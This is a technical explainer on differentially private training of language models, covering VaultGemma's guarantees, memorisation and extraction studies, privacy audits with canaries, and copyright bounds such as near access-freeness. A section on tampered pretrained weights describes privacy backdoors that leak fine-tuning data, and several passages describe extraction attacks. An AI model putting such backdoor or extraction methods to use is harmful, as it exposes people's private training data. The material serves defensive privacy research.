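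The published ε and δ probably overstate the privacy loss when a sequence has only a few copies. Google trained for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. If the 13 trillion tokens of training data make up 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence has a 0.004% chance of entering a batch, and the Gaussian formula gives a μ of about 0.05. Five copies raise μ to 0.23, which limits a membership test's advantage to 0.09. At 50 copies the limit is 0.76. This estimate is rough, and the formula is unreliable for rare events such as guessing a ten-digit number, but it suggests that protection against membership tests is gradually lost over tens of copies.

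The guarantee substantially reduced the model's accuracy. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, VaultGemma scored 39. Google's non-private Gemma 3 with a billion weights scored 61, and GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 48. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52, Gemma 3 scored 71 and GPT-2 scored 51. Google's comparison of VaultGemma with models from about five years earlier therefore seems fair overall, though somewhat generous to VaultGemma on HellaSwag.

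Google's test for memorisation checked whether a model completes a training passage when given its opening, which is known as discoverable extraction. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common method. Google also counted continuations with up to 10% of the tokens edited as memorised. The test found no memorisation in about a million passages. If these were a random sample, the true rate is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. All the non-private Gemma models showed some memorisation in the same test.

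### An independent test on frequent text

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked instead at passages that a model was likely to have memorised. They used 14,460 passages from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of mostly English text. They report that each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile and that its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. They gave each model those 50 tokens and compared its output with the next 50 in the passage.

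| Model | Exact, one try | Up to 10% edited, one try | Exact, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages exactly, which is compatible with Google's result because Google measured how often the model reproduces typical training text, while Diwan and colleagues tested a small, carefully chosen set of passages. If each of the 1,100 passages occurred 50 times in VaultGemma's training data, together they would make up 5.5 million of 13 trillion tokens, and a random sample of a million passages would include fewer than one of them on average.

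The result is also consistent with the theorem, but five copies of each passage cannot explain it. Suppose every continuation was as hard to guess as a random code and occurred in exactly five of VaultGemma's sequences. Group privacy then limits the average chance of completing a given passage to about 4 in 10 million, and the expected number of completions among all 14,460 to about 0.005. Even with ten copies each, the limit on the expected number would be about 120. If the training met its stated guarantee, most of the 1,100 passages must have appeared much more often in Google's data or been fairly easy to guess.

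Both explanations are plausible. Google's mixture could repeat documents, and the Pile shares many sources with other web collections. The passages also come from a benchmark whose designers wanted them to be "somewhat easy-to-extract", according to a description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a software index. They chose only passages that another model, GPT-Neo, could be made to generate exactly. Such passages are more likely than average to be licences, forms or other text that a second model could partly predict.

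Even the count of five is open to some doubt. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* describes the targets in the same benchmark as "1-eidetic", a term for memorised text that occurs in only one training document. The count is also for the Pile, not for Google's data. Diwan and colleagues had no access to Google's data, so they could not check how many times, if any, VaultGemma had trained on each passage.

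The most convincing evidence of memorisation is one example in which VaultGemma, given the first half of a SHA-1 hash (a random-looking string of 40 characters), produced the second half. The probability of guessing it by chance is less than one in 10²⁴, so the hash was almost certainly in the training data. Hashes of popular files can occur in thousands of documents, and the guarantee does not protect text repeated that often.

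The comparison between models does not show how much private training helped. Diwan and colleagues attribute VaultGemma's rate, about 30% lower than Gemma 2's, to differential privacy, but Gemma 2 has twice as many weights, and larger models tend to memorise more. The Llama model is similar in size to VaultGemma but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also a weaker language model, and a weaker model completes fewer guessable passages whether or not it has memorised them. Isolating the effect of private training would require comparing VaultGemma with the same model trained on the same sequences without clipping and noise.

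In a second test, Diwan and colleagues sent 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is" and matched two of the answers to real people through web searches. They acknowledge that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. The 1% rate is also hard to interpret because six templates and ten names give at most 60 different prompts. The model always chose its most likely next token, so a repeated prompt would get the same answer.

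### How many copies it takes

An experimenter who controls the training data can avoid these problems. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a set of 75,000 fine-tuning examples. Each address or number occurred between 1 and 50 times. After fine-tuning with LoRA, they prompted four models with the text before each one. Without clipping or noise, the models returned the following shares:

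| Model | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 16% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 47% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 62% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 46% |

Each column contains different addresses and numbers, so some could have been easier to memorise than others. To check this, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets, varying the number of copies. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten, which is strong evidence that repetition itself caused the increase.

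Noor and colleagues emphasise how much the models differ, but the training settings seem to matter at least as much. In another set of runs, with settings chosen for each model's performance, VaultGemma returned 96% of the secrets that occurred ten times, compared with none in the table. Knowing the model is therefore not enough to determine how many copies of a secret are safe. VaultGemma's private pretraining evidently did not protect the data that Noor and colleagues added later, which its guarantee never covered.

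With differentially private fine-tuning at ε = 5, the four models returned no secrets in 9,600 attempts across all frequencies and three random seeds, even when a secret occurred 50 times. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. It cut Llama's extraction rate for secrets that occurred ten times from 64% to 2%. For those that occurred 50 times, it left Llama's rate at 100% and raised Gemma 3's from 62% to 83%.

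The theorem cannot explain this success, because 50 copies at ε = 5 give a combined ε of 250. Part of the reason may be that the private models learned too little of anything. On a task where the model judges how two sentences are related, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing among the three answers. However, in the runs with settings chosen for performance, Gemma 2 at ε = 5 scored 0.96 on finding personal data in a text, compared with 0.995 without privacy, and still returned no secrets at 50 copies. Clipping and noise probably make it hard to learn an exact string from a small share of the examples, but leave enough signal to learn a task shared by tens of thousands of examples. Noor and colleagues sampled at most ten answers per secret, so a longer attack might still find something.

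### Overlap with pretraining data

A fine-tuning record can also have copies in the pretraining data, which private fine-tuning does not protect. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, studied how such overlap affects leakage. They took models pretrained on the Pile and fine-tuned them on three kinds of text: passages from the Pile, held-out passages from the same sources, and unrelated text such as German Wikipedia. They ran membership attacks and measured the AUC, which is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member and equals 0.5 for guessing.

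At ε = 8, Marek and colleagues' strongest attack on a billion-parameter model had an average AUC of 0.78 for text from the Pile's sources and 0.73 for unrelated text. For the one source where they tested both pretraining and held-out passages, the AUC was 0.76 for the pretraining passages and 0.77 for the held-out ones. They conclude that similarity to the pretraining data raises the risk, even without direct overlap.

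This conclusion needs caution, because some of Marek and colleagues' results at ε = 0.1 are higher than the guarantee allows. If members and non-members come from a random split, an ε of 0.1 limits the expected AUC to 0.525, or to 0.55 if the guarantee covers only adding or removing a record. They report averages of 0.61 and 0.64, and one value of 0.80. Such values could come from choosing the best attack settings afterwards, from differences between the two groups of text, or from an error in the private training. Any of these could also have affected the results at ε = 8. A simpler attack, which compares the fine-tuned model with the original one, stayed within the limit at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8 its average AUC was 0.55 for similar text and 0.51 for unrelated text, which gives their conclusion some support, but the effect is small.

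Their results on the pretraining data are easier to interpret. After private fine-tuning, most of the models could still reproduce more than 460 passages memorised in pretraining. One method, which trains a short prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged, reduced the number to about 430 at ε = 0.1. Adding noise during fine-tuning evidently does little to erase what a model has already memorised.

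### Removing copies or enlarging the unit

The easiest remedy is deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorised text ten times less often. Under differential privacy, deduplication also reduces k, and at ε = 2 every copy removed lowers the permitted ratio by a factor of 7.4. However, the trainer can no longer repeat good sources on purpose, as Google did, and deduplication cannot remove a phone number that occurs in many otherwise different documents.

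Deduplication has to be part of the privacy analysis if the guarantee is meant to cover the original documents. A deduplication program might group similar documents and keep one from each group. Alice's email may resemble twenty others that do not resemble one another. The program may then keep only one of the twenty-one emails, whereas it would have kept all twenty of the others if hers were absent. Her one email therefore changes the training data by about twenty emails, so an ε that covers a change of one sequence after deduplication does not cover her decision to contribute the email.

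Making the unit a document or a person solves more of the problem. For a person-level guarantee, often called user-level privacy, the trainer samples people instead of sequences, combines each person's text into one gradient and clips that gradient to length C. Someone with a thousand emails then has no more influence on a step than someone with one. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* recommends this unit where the data clearly map to users, as they would with company email or a phone keyboard.

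Larger privacy units leave fewer units in the dataset. When the noise multiplier is large, halving the number of units doubles the noise in the average gradient for a given μ, by the earlier formula. If VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences came from 100 million people, making each person a unit would raise this noise by a factor of about 127. Averaging over a person's text makes each gradient more informative, which partly offsets the added noise. Prolific writers also lose most of their influence, though they may be the only source on a specialist topic.

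A trainer can instead keep at most k sequences per person and rely on group privacy. The μ for each sequence must then be k times smaller than the target μ for the person, and the trainer has to discard any sequences above the cap. Neither approach is practical for most web text, because nobody knows which pages come from the same person.

Even when authors are known and each author's texts form one unit, an email from Bob that contains Alice's phone number belongs to Bob's unit. The trainer could instead define Alice's unit as every text that mentions her, but would first have to find all of those texts, including the ones that don't use her name. An email that mentions ten people would then belong to ten units, so clipping each person's gradient separately would no longer limit one unit's influence to C.

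## Measuring how much a trained model leaks

The ε that a privacy accountant computes is an upper limit on how much a training procedure can leak. The true value may be much lower, as Carlini and colleagues' results at an ε of a billion suggest. A privacy audit estimates a lower limit. The auditor attacks the procedure, counts how often the attack succeeds, and works out the smallest ε that would allow that success rate.

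### From error rates to a lower bound

Most auditors plant canaries, which are artificial examples whose only purpose is to show how much the model leaks about them. In the simplest kind of audit, they train many models with a canary and many without it, and run a membership test on each. Let TPR be the test's true-alarm rate and FPR its false-alarm rate. The definition of differential privacy limits TPR to e^ε · FPR + δ, and solving for ε gives a lower bound:

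$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

The verdict "out" gives another bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), and the auditor can use whichever is larger.

Tests with very few false alarms give the highest lower bounds on ε. With δ = 0, a test that catches 60% of members at a false-alarm rate of 40% shows only that ε is at least 0.41. A test that catches 20% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has almost the same advantage, but it shows that ε is at least 5.3.

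### How many models an audit needs

The formula uses true probabilities, but an auditor has only counts. Suppose an auditor trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without, and the test makes no mistakes. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) used these numbers of models. Putting the observed false-alarm rate of zero into the formula would make ε infinite. But a test with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would produce no false alarms on the 200 models without the canary about 13% of the time.

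Auditors therefore replace each observed rate with whichever end of its confidence interval is less favourable to the attack. They usually use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for any sample size. At 95% confidence overall, the perfect result above puts the false-alarm rate below 1.8% and the true-alarm rate above 98.2%, which gives a lower bound on ε of about 4.0. With 1,000 models of each kind, this bound can reach at most 5.6, and with 10,000 at most 7.9. An audit with 200 models of each kind therefore cannot distinguish ε = 4 from ε = 8, however good the attack is.

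Small counts can also produce a lower bound that the evidence doesn't support. If a test flags 11 models with the canary and one without, the uncorrected estimate is ln 11, or 2.4. The corrected estimate is zero, even if the auditor trained thousands of models.

Modi and colleagues examine statistical shortcuts that many published audits take. One is choosing the test's best threshold on the same models used to estimate the final error rates, which favours thresholds that did well by chance. Another is assuming that the true trade-off function is Gaussian and extrapolating from a single point on it. They give counterexamples to the Gaussian assumption for randomly sampled batches and for attackers who see only the final model. When they chose the threshold on separate models, their own lower bounds often shrank by a factor of 3 to 10.

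### Canaries that stand out

The choice of canary can matter as much as the number of models. Developers of language models have often used strings of random tokens as canaries. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looked for canaries that are easier to detect. Each one was ordinary text followed by a secret, usually a single token. The attack labelled a canary as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it was low enough. The secret that worked most consistently was a new token that occurs nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns to produce it only from the canaries.

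The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, fine-tuned without differential privacy. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack detected 4.2% of members with random canaries and 49.6% with new tokens. The implied ε rises from ln 4.2, or 1.4, to ln 49.6, or 3.9. Both ε values are estimates without a confidence correction.

The model's training had not become less private between the two measurements. Ordinary fine-tuning has no proved ε, and the true value could be far above 3.9. Panda and colleagues warn that developers who rely on random canaries may underestimate how much their models leak. The same caution applies to tests on typical training text, such as Google's for VaultGemma. A loss-based audit can also miss text that a model outputs only in response to unrelated prompts.

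### Auditing from a single training run

Training a large language model 400 times to audit it is impractical. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to plant many canaries in a single training run instead. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) points out that the audit then takes no more compute than training the model.

For their audits, Panda and colleagues generated 1,000 canaries, added a random half of them to the training data and trained the model once. The attack then made 100 guesses about which canaries had been included. The canaries' losses are not independent, because all the canaries affect the same model. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) notes that this invalidates ordinary bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the canaries as if their losses were independent.

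The auditor can instead rely on the random choice of canaries, with a separate coin toss deciding whether to include each one. If δ is zero, even an attacker who knows all the other tosses can guess a given one correctly with probability at most p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the earlier limit for an even prior. The chance of getting many guesses right is therefore no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability p. At ε = 1, p is 73%, and the chance of getting 81 or more out of 100 right is less than 5%. An attack that gets 81 right therefore shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1. At 99% confidence and δ = 10⁻⁵, even 100 correct guesses out of 100 show only that ε is at least 2.99, so an audit of this size cannot show that ε is as high as 4.

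Panda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with differential privacy at ε = 4 and gave the attack only the final model's token probabilities. Averaged over four combinations of dataset and fine-tuning method, the audit found an ε of at least 0.97 with new tokens and at least 0.09 with random ones. Under the theorem, the odds on membership can grow by a factor of up to 55. The audit with new tokens showed growth by a factor of about 2.6.

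Even this result required training on each canary about 100 times. With fewer steps at the same ε, so that the model trained on each canary about once, the audit detected no leakage. Language models often train on most of their pretraining text only once, so the method may be of little use for auditing pretraining.

Planting many canaries at once also weakens the attack. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify interference between the effects of different examples as the main obstacle. Suppose, for example, that a procedure publishes the number of canaries in its data with a little noise added. An auditor who plants one canary and repeats the procedure many times can detect it easily. If the auditor instead plants about 500 out of 1,000 canaries in a single run, the published total reveals almost nothing about whether any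 particular canary was included.

*Detectability without Interference* (2026) proposes canaries meant to avoid this problem and tests them on image classifiers. At a proved ε of 10, two versions of its canaries gave average lower bounds of 0.72 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 between runs. At ε = 1, every kind of canary gave a bound close to zero. *Let's Ask Gauss* reports tighter audits from using the canaries' numerical scores without first turning them into yes-or-no guesses.

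### Two explanations for the gap

If an audit finds an ε of 1 and the proof gives an upper bound of 4, the proof may overestimate the leakage, with the true value close to 1, or the audit's attack may be weak, and a better one would get much closer to 4.

The proven bound is probably pessimistic for most people's data. The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes the attacker sees every noisy update, and theorists have proved that for some procedures, hiding the intermediate models greatly reduces the privacy loss. The bound also has to hold for the most exposed record. When Modi and colleagues audited a digit classifier, they found a lower bound of 1.15 with a canary from a minority group and 0.04 with one from the majority group.

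But an audit can also miss a large part of the leakage. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audited a method for producing synthetic text from private data without training a model on it. Each user's records vote for the most similar texts in a public collection, and the program adds noise to the vote counts. A round of voting takes little computing, so the audit could include a million trials with the canary user and a million without, which left little statistical uncertainty. The proved ε was 1.695. With canaries made from real reviews and tweets, the best attack gave lower bounds of 0.56 and 0.68. With canaries made from random strings, it gave about 1.1 on both datasets, which closed 40% to 50% of the gap between the earlier bounds and the proved ε. The figures from real text may be more realistic for users who write ordinary reviews, but the guarantee is supposed to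 cover every user.

*Beyond Membership* (2025) demonstrates, on image models, another weakness of canaries that resemble training data. How well they work depends on the clipping length, the learning rate and the number of steps, so an audit may find little leakage only because the training settings did not suit its canaries.

Modi and colleagues deliberately lowered the audited ε without changing the proved ε. Periodically during training, they drop the examples with the largest gradients. Each example's gradient depends only on that example and the privately trained model, so neighbouring datasets still differ in one unit after filtering, and the original proof applies. At a proved ε of 10, audits using one kind of canary had produced lower bounds on ε of 2.93 for a photo classifier and 3.46 for a digit classifier. With the filter, both bounds fell to zero, and accuracy dropped by less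 than one percentage point.

They leave open whether the filtered procedure leaks less or existing audits have a blind spot. Both are probably partly true, since the filter removes the kind of unusual example that auditors often plant. The filter failed against a stronger attacker who could set the canaries' gradients directly and kept 500 copies just below the filter's cut-off. A low audited ε is therefore useful for comparing procedures under a fixed set of attacks, but it does not replace a proved ε.

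### Tampered pretrained weights

Companies often download pretrained weights and fine-tune them on private data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor in those weights that leaks the fine-tuning data rather than changing the model's answers. In tests on image classifiers fine-tuned with DP-SGD, an attacker who could only query the final model achieved a privacy loss close to the proved limit.

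The guarantee still holds if the supplier tampered with the starting weights, although tampering can raise the actual leakage as far as the guaranteed limit. The proof compares two runs that start from the same weights and differ in one private record. Clipping and noise limit that record's influence whatever the starting weights are. The supplier also chose the weights without seeing the private data, so they cannot contain any of it.

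Tampered weights undermine the common practice of choosing a large ε because audits find much less leakage than it allows. Suppose a company chooses ε = 8 because audits of similar models found an ε of about 1. The company expects an attacker who starts at even odds to be right at most 73% of the time, but a supplier who tampers with the weights may get close to the 99.97% that ε = 8 allows. The earlier audits used untampered weights, so they don't show how much this model leaks. An audit of the company's own model might also miss the leakage, because the tampering may expose only records that the supplier chose in advance.

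Feng and Tramèr conclude that loose guarantees, such as one deployed system's ε above 8, are unsafe when the supplier is untrusted. They add that any tighter proof for attackers who see only the final model must make assumptions that exclude tampered weights. A large ε is still acceptable where the theorem alone gives enough protection. For example, it sufficiently protects a random ten-digit number at ε = 8 and δ = 0, even if someone has tampered with the weights.

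Modi and colleagues cite two later audits that also came close to the proved limit with access to only the final model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) planted an image in the training data and exploited the model's starting weights, and Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) controlled the canary's gradient directly. Both audits used the statistical shortcuts described above, so their exact figures should be treated with some caution. Even so, the results make it harder to argue that hiding the intermediate models is enough to make a large ε safe.

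### Different leakage at the same ε

Measured leakage also varies between honestly trained models with the same guarantee. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same language models on the same data with different batch sizes, numbers of steps and learning rates, adjusting the noise to keep ε and δ fixed. To exclude models that had learned nothing, they kept only those with at least 90% of the best improvement in performance.

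In one experiment, Llama-2 with 7 billion weights was fine-tuned on profiles of invented authors and then asked which genre each author writes in. At ε = 8, models trained with some settings answered correctly for more than 80% of the authors, while models trained with others did very poorly. Changing only the random seed made much less difference.

These results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers one training example at a time. Paraphrasing had quadrupled this dataset, so the same fact could occur in several examples. A genre is also fairly easy to guess. Leakage could therefore be very high without violating the theorem, and the settings determined how much occurred.

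The learning rate does not enter the calculation of ε, because multiplying a noisy gradient by a number is post-processing. With a learning rate of almost zero, the model hardly changes and leaks almost nothing, whatever its ε. The other settings do enter the calculation, but one pair of ε and δ cannot capture all their effects on leakage. Hayes and colleagues showed this for the sampling probability, using reconstruction attacks.

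Hu and colleagues found more memorisation with larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates, even at a fixed ε. Tuning these settings for accuracy often increased memorisation. A company can therefore make its model leak more without changing the ε it publishes.

This makes it hard for a regulator to set a safe ε by testing examples. Suppose the regulator tests a model with ε = 8, finds little memorisation and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. Another company's model with ε = 6 might leak far more than the one the regulator tested. Hu and colleagues shuffled their data but calculated ε as if batches were sampled independently, so the models' true ε values may have differed somewhat, which makes the size of the variation slightly uncertain.

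### Evidence that the software works as claimed

If an audit's lower bound on ε is above the stated ε, then either the privacy proof or the program contains an error, barring statistical bad luck. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports an audit that caught flawed implementations in this way. Sun and He (2025), in *GPM*, describe attacks that exploited rounding errors in the noise of widely used algorithms, including DP-SGD. The attackers could tell from the output alone which of two neighbouring datasets the program had used, and they were right more than 92% of the time.

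Passing an audit is much weaker evidence, because a faulty or tampered noise source can pass output tests and still leave the data exposed. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore also needs evidence of how the model was trained. Sun and He recommend open-source software, formal verification and cryptographic proofs.

Open code lets outsiders check that the program clips each example's gradient separately, adds the right amount of noise and uses a sound random number generator, but not that the company used this code to train the model. A trusted inspector could repeat some of the training steps from saved weights and compare the results, but would need the private data and the random seeds. The company would have to keep the seeds secret from everyone else, since anyone who has them can work out the noise and subtract it.

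Formal verification can rule out many coding errors if the computer-checked proof covers the algorithm the company runs. Like open code, it does not prove that anyone used the correct program.

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, could fill that gap by letting a company prove that it carried out a specified computation without revealing the private data. The proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers, because a trainer who can choose the noise can make the noise useless. One remedy is to combine the trainer's random numbers with those of an outside party, so that neither controls the result. However, proving every step of a large training run would probably take an enormous amount of computation. If the company trained several models on the same data and picked the best, the proof for that model would not cover the other runs.

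## Bounding a model's text instead of its training

Private training limits what anyone can learn about a document from a model, even with access to the weights. A company that only sells access to a chatbot may need a weaker guarantee if its main worry is that the chatbot will print parts of a copyrighted novel. Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed one for this case, called near access-freeness, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). It covers only the text a model writes, and they leave aside whether the company is allowed to train on the novel.

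Under US law, someone who sues for copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. If two poets independently write the same poem, both hold a copyright. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a chatbot with a model that never had access to the work.

### The definition and its event bound

Let C be a protected work and safe_C a model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free on a prompt x if, for every protected work C and every possible output y,

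$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

This limits the max divergence between the two text distributions to k, measured in bits because the logarithm has base 2. Now let E be any set of outputs, such as all texts substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over the outputs in E gives the event bound:

$$p(E \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(E \mid x)$$

Suppose the safe model would print a certain 100-token poem with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 1/16 per token. At k = 20, the chatbot prints it with probability at most 2⁻³⁸⁰. A few bits therefore matter much less here than in privacy, where a single bit can reveal a diagnosis.

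The bound doesn't help when the safe model is likely to produce the work. For example, if a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will reproduce it too. Vyas and colleagues think this is the right outcome, since nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it.

They also allow KL divergence in place of max divergence, but a model with a small KL divergence can still copy occasionally, as with the leaked nine-digit number earlier. A model that recited the poem in 1% of its answers and otherwise wrote like the safe model would have a KL divergence of only about 3.9 bits. Getting an event bound from KL divergence also requires showing that log₂(p/safe_C) rarely strays far from its average.

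### Two models trained on separate halves

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be hopeless. Vyas and colleagues get by with two. They split the data so that each work is in only one half, and train model q₁ on one half and q₂ on the other. Whichever half contains C, the other model is safe for C. The combined model samples in proportion to the smaller of the two probabilities:

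$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}$$

Since the smaller probability is at most q₁ and at most q₂, p is at most 1/Z times either one. So k = −log₂ Z. To find Z, note that |q₁ − q₂| = q₁ + q₂ − 2 min{q₁, q₂} for every output. Summed over all outputs, the left side is twice the total variation distance and the right side is 2 − 2Z. Hence Z = 1 − TV, and

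$$k = -\log_2(1 - \text{TV}(q_1, q_2))$$

In the following example there are only three possible outputs, and only model 1 trained on the protected text.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected text | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Ordinary answer A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary answer B | 0.2 | 0.399999 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

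The smaller probabilities add up to about 0.5, so TV is 0.5 and k is 1 bit. Model 1 prints the protected text half the time, while the combined model prints it twice in a million answers, double the rate of the safe model. The combined model still gives the ordinary answers because both models are likely to give them. In general, the combined model is no further from either model than they are from each other, so it should write about as well as a model trained on half the data.

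Long outputs have too many possible texts for anyone to compute Z directly. Instead, a program can draw a complete output from any model, even one trained on all the data, and accept it only if its probability under that model is at most 2^k times its probability under each safe model. Otherwise the program draws again. If it accepts a share ν of the draws, the result is near access-free with k + log₂(1/ν) bits.

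Vyas and colleagues tried this on a generator of tiny photographs, after adding many copies of two extra pictures to its training data. With a threshold of 500 bits, the program rejected 3.5% of draws, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. An exact copy remains practically impossible even with a bound of about 500 bits, because they estimate that a typical picture of this kind has a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰ under the safe model. The estimate does not cover near-copies, which are much more numerous.

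For language models, they applied the two-model formula to each token in turn. With 350 million weights per model, the combined model had a slightly lower loss than either half-model (3.16 against 3.2), and k averaged 7% of the entropy of the next token. The bits of k add up over a passage, but longer passages are also less probable to begin with. If every token matched this average, a passage with a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ under the safe model would have a probability of at most 2⁻²⁷⁹ under the combined one. However, k is likely to be higher for memorised passages, because the two models disagree most on them.

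### How it differs from differential privacy

Near access-freeness is a property of finished models, so its probabilities don't include the randomness of training. Training can use any method and doesn't need added noise. However, a second model has to run alongside the first whenever the chatbot generates text.

In exchange, the guarantee does not protect the weights, which could contain every book in full. It also limits only how much more likely an output becomes, not how much less likely. If adding the protected text to the data turned model 2 in the example into model 1, the training method's ε would have to be at least ln 500,000, or 13.1, with δ at zero. The combination of the same two models has a k of 1 bit.

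Conversely, if a procedure that trains a model and then samples an answer is ε-differentially private, its answers are near access-free with k = 1.44ε bits, where the safe model is the same procedure run on the training data without the work. At ε = 2, k is about 2.9 bits.

The two guarantees differ when a work is in both halves of the data. Suppose both models in the example print the protected text half the time and agree on everything else. Then TV and k are both 0, which would suggest perfect protection, but the combined model also prints the text half the time. The theorem still holds, but neither of the original models was safe. Differential privacy weakens more gradually, from ε to 2ε for two copies. For works that occur in up to m documents, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts, so that each work is missing from at least one part. With seven copies, this requires training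 eight models, each on an eighth of the data, and the trainer has to know that seven is the maximum.

### Copying from a near access-free model

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still let its users copy training data word for word. One of his two proofs concerns the choice of prompt. Copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas, so a user may well describe a book's ideas to a chatbot without having read the book. Cohen constructs a training method that stores each work in a table under a description of its ideas. The resulting model prints a work when the prompt matches its description, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model.

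The two-halves construction can be applied to this example. Model 1 has the book in its table and prints it with probability 1, while model 2 prints it with probability, say, one in a million. Model 1 gives every other output probability zero, so the smaller of the two probabilities is above zero only for the book. Z is therefore one in a million, and dividing by Z raises the book's probability to 1. The construction does not guarantee a small k on every prompt. On this prompt, k is about 20 bits, so the event bound still holds, because 2²⁰ times one in a million is about 1.

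This failure occurs only if model 1 is almost certain of its output. If it printed the book with probability 0.999 and otherwise gave ordinary answers in model 2's proportions, the combined model would print the book only 0.1% of the time. But applying the formula token by token makes near-certainty much more dangerous. Suppose model 1 gives each token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999 and model 2 gives it 0.1. The combined probability is then at least 0.1/0.101, or 99%, for each token, so the combined model produces a 100-token passage in full at least 37% of the time, compared with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under model 2 alone.

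The accept-or-reject version has a different weakness, because it may reject every draw on Cohen's prompt and run forever. A provider could stop it after a fixed number of draws n, and the chance of printing the book would then be at most n · 2^k times the safe model's chance. That seems a sensible repair, though some prompts would go unanswered.

Cohen's other proof uses repeated queries and covers models with a fixed k on every prompt. In it, a safe model answers every prompt with a coin toss, 0 or 1, while another model answers prompt number i with the i-th bit of the training data. Each of the second model's answers is at most twice as likely as under the safe model, so k is 1. A user who sends every number in turn obtains the whole dataset. Lowering k only slows this down. At k = 0.1, the model can still give the correct bit 53.6% of the time, and a majority vote over about 5,400 answers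 to the same prompt gets that bit wrong at most once in a million.

Near access-freeness limits the leakage from each answer to k bits, so the total it permits can grow to nk bits over n answers. The guarantee from private training, by contrast, holds for any number of prompts.

Both of Cohen's models are artificial, and he accepts that the guarantee may offer useful protection in many natural settings. There is some experimental evidence against this. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator, in which the attacker sends the same prompt many times and keeps the picture most similar to a target. With the target's original caption as the prompt, the success rate rose from 0.40% for a single picture to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, it rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. Their program accepted a fixed share of the draws instead of fixing k, so the theorem for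 the original method does not strictly apply to it.

### Blameless users and the clean room

Cohen's alternative focuses on the chatbot's user. No guarantee can stop a user who is determined to copy, but a user who does nothing wrong should be safe from copying by accident. Cohen defines such a user by analogy with the "clean room", which firms can use to build a compatible product without infringing. Engineers in a clean room receive the specification of the original product but never see the original.

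The clean room for a protected work c is an imaginary world in which the trainer removed c, and everything derived from it, before training. The user may send any number of prompts, edit the answers and draw on whatever they already know. A user is β-blameless if, for every c, their final text in c's clean room would copy c, or any protected work absent from the training data, with probability at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies a protected work in the real world with probability at most κ.

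Differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given protected work. Removing c and its derivatives then changes the data by at most one item. The user's whole session is post-processing, so moving from the clean room to the real world multiplies the chance of copying c by at most e^ε, plus δ. Adding up over the N protected works that the dataset draws on gives

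$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\,\beta + N\delta$$

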